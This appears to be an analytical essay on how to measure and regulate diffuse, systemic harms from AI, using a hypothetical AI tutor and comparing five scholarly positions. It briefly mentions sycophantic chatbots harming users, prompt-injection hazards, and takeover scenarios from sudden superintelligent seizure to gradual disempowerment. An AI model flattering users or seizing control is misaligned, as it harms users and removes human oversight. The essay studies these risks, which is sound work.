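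The law may help most with studying diffuse harm by giving researchers access to data. Approved researchers can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks or to check whether its remedies work. Others, including researchers at nonprofits, can use whatever is publicly accessible on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe how AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is using its approved access to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. Incident databases miss this kind of harm because no single summary would cause it and the news sites are not Google's users in the ordinary sense. Similar access to ChatGPT could let outsiders study its conversation logs with their own questions. So far, they have mostly been able to study those logs only on a company's terms.

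Researchers can request only data that the company holds, and OpenAI does not know which of its users later lost a job or a friend. Employment is also not among the risks the law lists. Publication is slow too. The first services the Commission designated under the law, in April 2023, published their assessments in November 2024. At that pace, the public would first see OpenAI's in the spring of 2028.

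### Field tests by public bodies

Governments can also gather evidence themselves. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which evaluates applications in three ways. In model testing, evaluators check whether the application does what its developer intended. In red teaming, testers try to make it break its rules. In field testing, ordinary people use it for everyday purposes, and evaluators study the conversations and the users' accounts of them.

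The pilot deliberately used harmless tasks, such as discussing television programmes without giving away the plot. This is a sensible way to develop a method because nobody gets hurt if an application fails, and evaluators can use the three kinds of test to check whether a weakness that red-teamers exploit ever affects ordinary users. But the field tests involve separate people in short sessions, so they can show how a person responds to an application but not how thousands of people respond to each other once they all have it. A public body could extend the approach by returning to the same users after six months, or by running a field test across a whole school or office.

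### The evidence that is still missing

The two main international assessments of AI agree that the available evidence on diffuse harm is poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes harms from AI-generated content, such as fraud and fake intimate images, as well documented, but says that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Incident databases likewise provide many cases but no reliable rate. The report also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave once deployed.

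The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings on July 1, 2026. In its announcement, the United Nations (2026) warns that governments that wait for proof may act too late, the same evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so the two reports are not fully independent.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that researchers poorly understand how individual exchanges with AI lead to effects on society, such as a loss of civic participation or social cohesion. Existing evidence, such as case studies and measures of engagement, provides snapshots "but not the cumulative trajectory". The panel recommends tracking systems after release through anonymised usage data, incident reports and outcomes that users report themselves, but notes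 that companies have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. Developers may have no usage data at all for models that anyone can download and run. Usage data and users' own reports would also miss people who do not use the system, such as an applicant who loses out on a job to someone with an AI-written cover letter.

The panel also found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary commitments, and reports that they rarely include any measure of their real-world effect. Some include only measures of inputs, such as the number of people trained. The European duties could have the same problem. A company can complete every assessment on time while the harm grows, and a regulator that only counts assessments would not notice. Some researchers therefore want rules that change automatically as evidence comes in, but somebody would have to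 measure the harm regularly for such rules to work.

Measurements from one country may not apply elsewhere. The panel contrasts the 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the studies also used different methods, which could explain part of the contrast. Neither result came from an incident report or a monitoring duty. The American researchers used payroll records and the Danish researchers used government registers, both of which existed long before anyone studied how chatbots affect employment.

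## Should safety assessment cover systemic harms?

Researchers disagree about whether safety assessment should cover systemic harms. Some would leave them out because safety engineers cannot yet measure them, while others consider them the gravest harms AI could cause, or even a route to human extinction. The answer depends partly on which step in the causal chain an assessor examines, as the example of an AI tutor shows.

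Suppose pupils who use the tutor get higher grades for coursework, but do worse than other pupils in an exam without it. This is roughly what happened to the Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot. Each of the tutor's answers is correct and polite, but even a single pupil who uses it loses some skill. If a whole country's pupils use it, universities may also be unable to tell from coursework grades who has learned the subject, and teachers may not notice who needs help. A developer can test for the loss of skill before release, but not for the effect on a country's schools.

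### Keep safety engineering narrow

Safety engineers have traditionally tried to prevent physical harm to people, property and the environment. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) propose adding psychological harm to that list, but not systemic harm. They argue that systemic harms are hard to handle at every step of a risk assessment because they develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the system. An engineer who had to estimate how much an AI tutor would weaken a country's science by 2040 could only guess, and including the guess would make the rest of the assessment less credible.

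They also worry that "safety" will come to mean the absence of anything bad, and quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, call this process "concept creep", a term from psychology for when a word for harm spreads both to milder cases and to new kinds of case. A narrow definition of safety need not mean neglecting other harms. Fearnley and colleagues assign social, political and economic harms to "ethical AI", a wider category that includes safe AI.

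Psychological harm seems more manageable to them because clinicians already have ways to measure distress, and some laws already recognise it. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". They illustrate the method with a bow-tie diagram, which puts an unwanted event, such as an abusive chatbot reply, in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Engineers then add safeguards on each side, such as tougher testing to prevent the event and limits on use to reduce the damage.

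But the distinction is hard to maintain, as one of their own examples shows. Dora is an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If it handles all the easy cases, clinicians see only the hard ones, and may burn out and give worse care. This could happen even if Dora made no mistakes, so the harm is second-order. If safety engineers can assess how a tool changes a clinic's work, they can probably assess some effects on schools and workplaces too.

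Environmental damage also used to lie outside safety engineering. Fearnley and colleagues cite its inclusion as evidence that engineers can learn to assess a new kind of harm by working with specialists. Like systemic harm, pollution often builds up slowly from many sources and harms each person only a little, so the precedent supports working with economists to assess systemic harm.

The tutor example shows a gap in the proposal. Fearnley and colleagues mention "cognitive atrophy" as a psychological harm but define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. A pupil who is pleased with her grades and has not noticed what she failed to learn feels no distress. Adding loss of skill to the definition would close the gap without making engineers responsible for the whole education system.

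### Protect people's ability to catch mistakes

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, would widen the scope much further. They argue that the most serious failures leave people and institutions less able to notice and correct errors. Organisations rarely adopt an obviously broken system, but they come to trust one that is usually right and gradually stop checking it.

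A more accurate model can therefore do more harm, as an invented example shows. A clinic's old software gets 10% of cases wrong, and its doctors catch 90% of those errors, so 1% of patients receive a wrong result. A new model gets only 4% of cases wrong, but the doctors have come to trust it and catch only half of its errors, so 2% of patients receive a wrong result. A benchmark would show only the fall in the error rate from 10% to 4%.

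Kasneci and Kasneci want assessors to examine five things:

- whether a system represents evidence and uncertainty honestly
- whether its permissions hold up under attack
- whether it stays safe across sessions and updates
- whether the organisation using it can still audit and overrule it
- whether it degrades the information that people and later AI systems rely on

They suggest measurements for each. An organisation could plant errors in its own work and count how many its reviewers catch, or record how long it takes to detect and recover from real errors. It should also decide in advance which results would stop or reverse a release, and should not count faster work as progress until it has checked that people can still trace and challenge mistakes.

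In a supervised session, researchers could insert a wrong step into some of an AI tutor's explanations and count how many pupils notice. They could repeat the test after a term and compare the result with that of pupils who had learned without the tutor. This partly answers the objection that nobody can measure systemic harms, because it tests for a present weakness instead of forecasting its consequences.

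However, Kasneci and Kasneci describe their paper as a perspective piece that does not estimate how common these failures are. The studies they draw on, which cover over-trust, attacks on AI agents and models trained on AI-written text, make the argument plausible but do not show how many institutions have lost the ability to correct themselves. Some hazards they list, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document that a model reads, can also cause first-order harm that ordinary security tests already check for.

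Measurements of systemic harms can be ambiguous too. A fall in reported near misses could mean that people are making fewer mistakes or that they have stopped looking. If reviewers approve almost everything, they may be careless or the model may be very good, as Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge. Planted errors help distinguish these cases, but somebody still has to decide what detection rate is too low.

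### Change how regulation works

A law that sorts AI systems into fixed risk classes assumes that regulators can list the harms in advance, that their causes will stay the same, and that companies will not reorganise around the rules. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that all three assumptions fail when people adapt.

Paz illustrates this with a hypothetical law that requires bias audits and human oversight for high-risk hiring software. Employers respond by splitting the software so that one program filters applications, another makes recommendations, and a person approves the recommendations. Each part falls below the legal threshold, and audits of the parts miss discrimination that arises from their combination. Small firms that cannot afford to comply leave the market. Official figures show high compliance, but applicants still face discrimination and find it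 harder to work out who is responsible.

The alternative is for regulators to treat each rule as an experiment. They would map who makes which decisions and why, simulate how companies might respond to the rule, monitor the results, and change the rule if it does not work.

This would demand a lot of a regulator. Suppose it requires AI tutors to offer a hint before giving an answer, and a company complies by showing a useless hint for one second. To discover that the rule has failed, the regulator needs years of results from exams taken without AI, including some from regions where the rule takes effect later. It also needs staff who can tell a good simulation from a bad one, and the legal power to change the rule quickly. The European Union had to pass an amendment just to postpone parts of its AI Act. Officials must also be able to admit that a rule has failed without losing their jobs.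 Paz recognises the need for long-run data, simulations, the power to revise rules and a willingness to admit uncertainty, but does not estimate the cost.

However, rules that change easily make it harder for companies to plan, and the largest companies can lobby at every revision. A regulator that can rewrite its own rules is also less accountable to elected legislators. In the hiring example, a simpler remedy would be to regulate the whole hiring decision, however many programs contribute to it. An invented scenario can show how one badly drawn risk class might fail, but it can't establish Paz's view that no refinement would make fixed risk classes work.

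### Rely on resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, even if AI progress does not slow down, because turning new methods into products takes time and organisations take longer still to adopt them. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, which gives individuals, institutions and governments many chances to influence the outcome.

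The guide also gives a good reason not to judge social effects before release, which is that experts predict them badly. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. The harm from sycophantic chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many had expected had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. An assessor who relied on such forecasts would block some harmless products and approve some harmful ones.

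Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines it as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. In the tutor example, a resilient school system would keep some exams free of AI and train teachers to recognise pupils who depend on it. The original essay presented resilience mainly as a defence against catastrophes, and they concede in the guide that the essay should have been clearer about more diffuse risks.

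Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of restrictions that act on anticipated harm, burden companies that are not directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They mostly have misuse in mind, such as cyberattacks, where an attacker is to blame. Nobody misuses the tutor, so its developer cannot blame an attacker, and once a trial has shown that pupils lose skill, the harm is no longer just anticipated.

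Resilience is difficult to rely on because people have to notice a harm before they can adapt to it. Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security, which improved after internet worms had caused obvious damage worth billions of dollars. A gradual loss of skill doesn't cause the same alarm, especially when teachers see coursework grades going up. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have invested little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together. In a presentation of the same ideas, Narayanan sums up the policy as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". Those two aims can conflict, because if every school adopts the tutor at once, researchers have no schools left for comparison.

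The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and objects to labelling risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. Chatbots provide mixed evidence on speed. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users within three years, but individuals can start using a product much faster than institutions can reorganise around it. Diffuse harm can arise in that gap, for example when pupils use a chatbot for homework years before their school changes how it teaches and tests them.

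### Treat small harms as a route to catastrophe

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

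In her illustration, by 2040 AI has spread convincing fakes, made homes and networks easier to attack, extended surveillance and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. A society without this earlier damage might have survived the blackout, but in this one fragile markets crash, people who no longer know what to believe cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

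Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs no final shock:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute. Firms and governments that are slow to adopt it lose ground to those that are quicker.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can afford to be less responsive because they depend less on taxing their citizens.
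4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
5. People eventually lose the power to direct resources or influence decisions, perhaps even to secure their basic needs, and cannot get it back.

This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. The tutor could contribute a little at the second step, since people with weaker skills are easier to replace. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and individuals to invest less in skills they think AI will soon make unnecessary, which would speed up the replacement.

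The argument is weakest between its fourth and fifth steps. Losses can reinforce each other without growing forever. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on some scale. Each point lost costs them 0.6 points of political influence, and each point of political influence lost costs them another 0.5 points of economic influence. Each trip around this loop adds 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, times the previous economic loss, so the total economic loss levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14 points. The loss would grow without limit only if each trip added at least as much as the one before. Nobody has measured these effects, so we can't tell from the existence of a loop which case we are in.

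Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the same incentives act on the economy, culture and the state separately. If AI keeps improving, it could keep causing new losses even when the feedback between them is weak. The argument then depends on whether people resist strongly enough and for long enough.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both accounts underestimate how much people would resist losing influence. He says they include only feedback that makes things worse and portray people as onlookers. Unions, voters and protest movements could change the course of events. Screenwriters in the United States, for instance, went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Differences between countries could also matter. Europe, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so people need not lose influence everywhere at once.

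This criticism goes slightly too far. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why resistance might backfire. For example, taxing AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs could make citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. But explaining how resistance could fail doesn't show that it would fail everywhere and permanently. Jedlička's alternative is not especially comforting either, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict. His best-known example of resistance, the machine-breaking Luddites, also had little lasting direct effect.

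Kasirzadeh's chain is also weakest at the end. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be irreversible. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and what warning signs would come before them.

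Someone who doubts the catastrophe can still support much of the monitoring these papers recommend. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to workers, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much of the widely read or watched material is still created by people. These figures would help detect ordinary systemic harm, whether or not it could lead to anything worse.

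### Is the evidence good enough to block a release?

For the tutor's effect on individual pupils, it could be. Suppose the developer again wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations, this time in scores on exams taken without AI. If pupils' scores were independent, the trial would need about 392 pupils in each group. But classmates share a teacher, so their scores tend to be similar, and the trial should assign whole classes at random. With 25 pupils per class and a correlation of 0.2 between classmates' scores, it needs 1 + 24 × 0.2, or 5.8, times as many pupils, which is about 2,270 pupils, or 91 classes, per group.

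A large company or an education ministry could run such a trial in one term. It would need far fewer people than the trial for mental health crises discussed earlier, because every pupil takes the exam while very few users have a crisis. A single term would not show whether pupils later catch up, but a clear loss would be reason enough to delay the tutor and redesign it. In the Turkish trial, a version of the tutor that gave hints largely avoided the loss.

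The effect on universities' trust in grades, by contrast, appears only when most pupils have the tutor, so no trial before release could measure it, and a forecast would be too uncertain to justify a ban. The narrow view of safety is therefore right about this national effect, but skipping the exam for the same reason would be a mistake.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to assess because people use them for thousands of things. Developers cannot run a trial for every use, but they could test a few common ones, such as homework.

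### Who should be responsible?

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a literature review that began with 1,781 documents, concludes that systemic risks rarely have a single source. Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* points out that the causes may lie in how developers collected data, how people use the product or what is happening in society. This makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable after harm occurs, and it is easier to decide beforehand who should check what.

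The tutor's developer decides whether it gives hints or answers, while the school decides how many hours pupils spend with it and how often they work alone. The education ministry sets the exams and has the results of pupils who never used the tutor. Making the developer solely responsible would mean holding it accountable for the schools' choices. If responsibility fell only on the schools, each would have to discover the same flaw for itself, and a school with four classes in a year could not run a trial that needs 182 classes.

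A reasonable division of responsibility would have the developer test pupils' unaided skill before release and publish the result. Schools would keep some schoolwork free of AI, and the ministry would track exam results for years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reliance on the institutions that deploy AI works well when a school buys an AI tutor, but less well when a pupil uses a free chatbot at home, because no institution stands between her and the developer. Only the developer can then see how pupils use the chatbot or change how it responds to homework, so the developer should carry more of the responsibility.

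### How should benefits count?

Higher coursework grades, the tutor's most visible effect, may not be a benefit. If universities have a fixed number of places, a higher grade helps one pupil only when other pupils' grades rise less. An assessor should instead count what pupils learn, how much time they save and whether they enjoy the subject more.

Pupils who learn without an AI tutor can still use AI as adults, so the common defence that adults will always have AI, just as they have calculators, does not by itself justify such tools. Suppose pupils who used the tutor and pupils who did not would both score 80 as adults with AI, but would score 50 and 60 respectively without it. The tutor's users would then do no better with AI, and would do 10 points worse whenever they had to work alone or check whether the AI was right. The defence holds only if pupils use the time they save to learn something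 more valuable.

Averages can also hide large differences between pupils. In a hypothetical country with 100,000 pupils, 30,000 have nobody to help them at home, and the tutor raises their unaided exam scores by 6 points each. The other 70,000 rely on it too much and lose 4 points each. Giving the tutor to everyone lowers the average by 1 point, but giving it only to the pupils who gain would raise the average by 1.8 points. Schools could not identify those pupils perfectly, but an assessment that considers only whether to approve or block the tutor would miss this option.

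The five positions treat benefits differently. Fearnley and colleagues ask whether a risk is acceptable, which allows it to be weighed against the product's benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the benefits lost to a restriction a serious drawback, since most users of the restricted tool would have done no harm with it. Paz would judge a rule by its effects on the whole system, including whether it drives small competitors out of the market. Kasneci and Kasneci would count the tutor's gains as progress only once they knew that pupils and teachers could still catch its mistakes.

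Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI's benefits are part of the problem, because people hand work over to AI when it is useful. A hundred products could each do more good than harm when assessed separately, yet together leave people with few skills that anyone needs. Assessing each product more carefully would not reveal this. A country could detect it by regularly testing what a random sample of pupils and adults can do without AI, whichever products they use.
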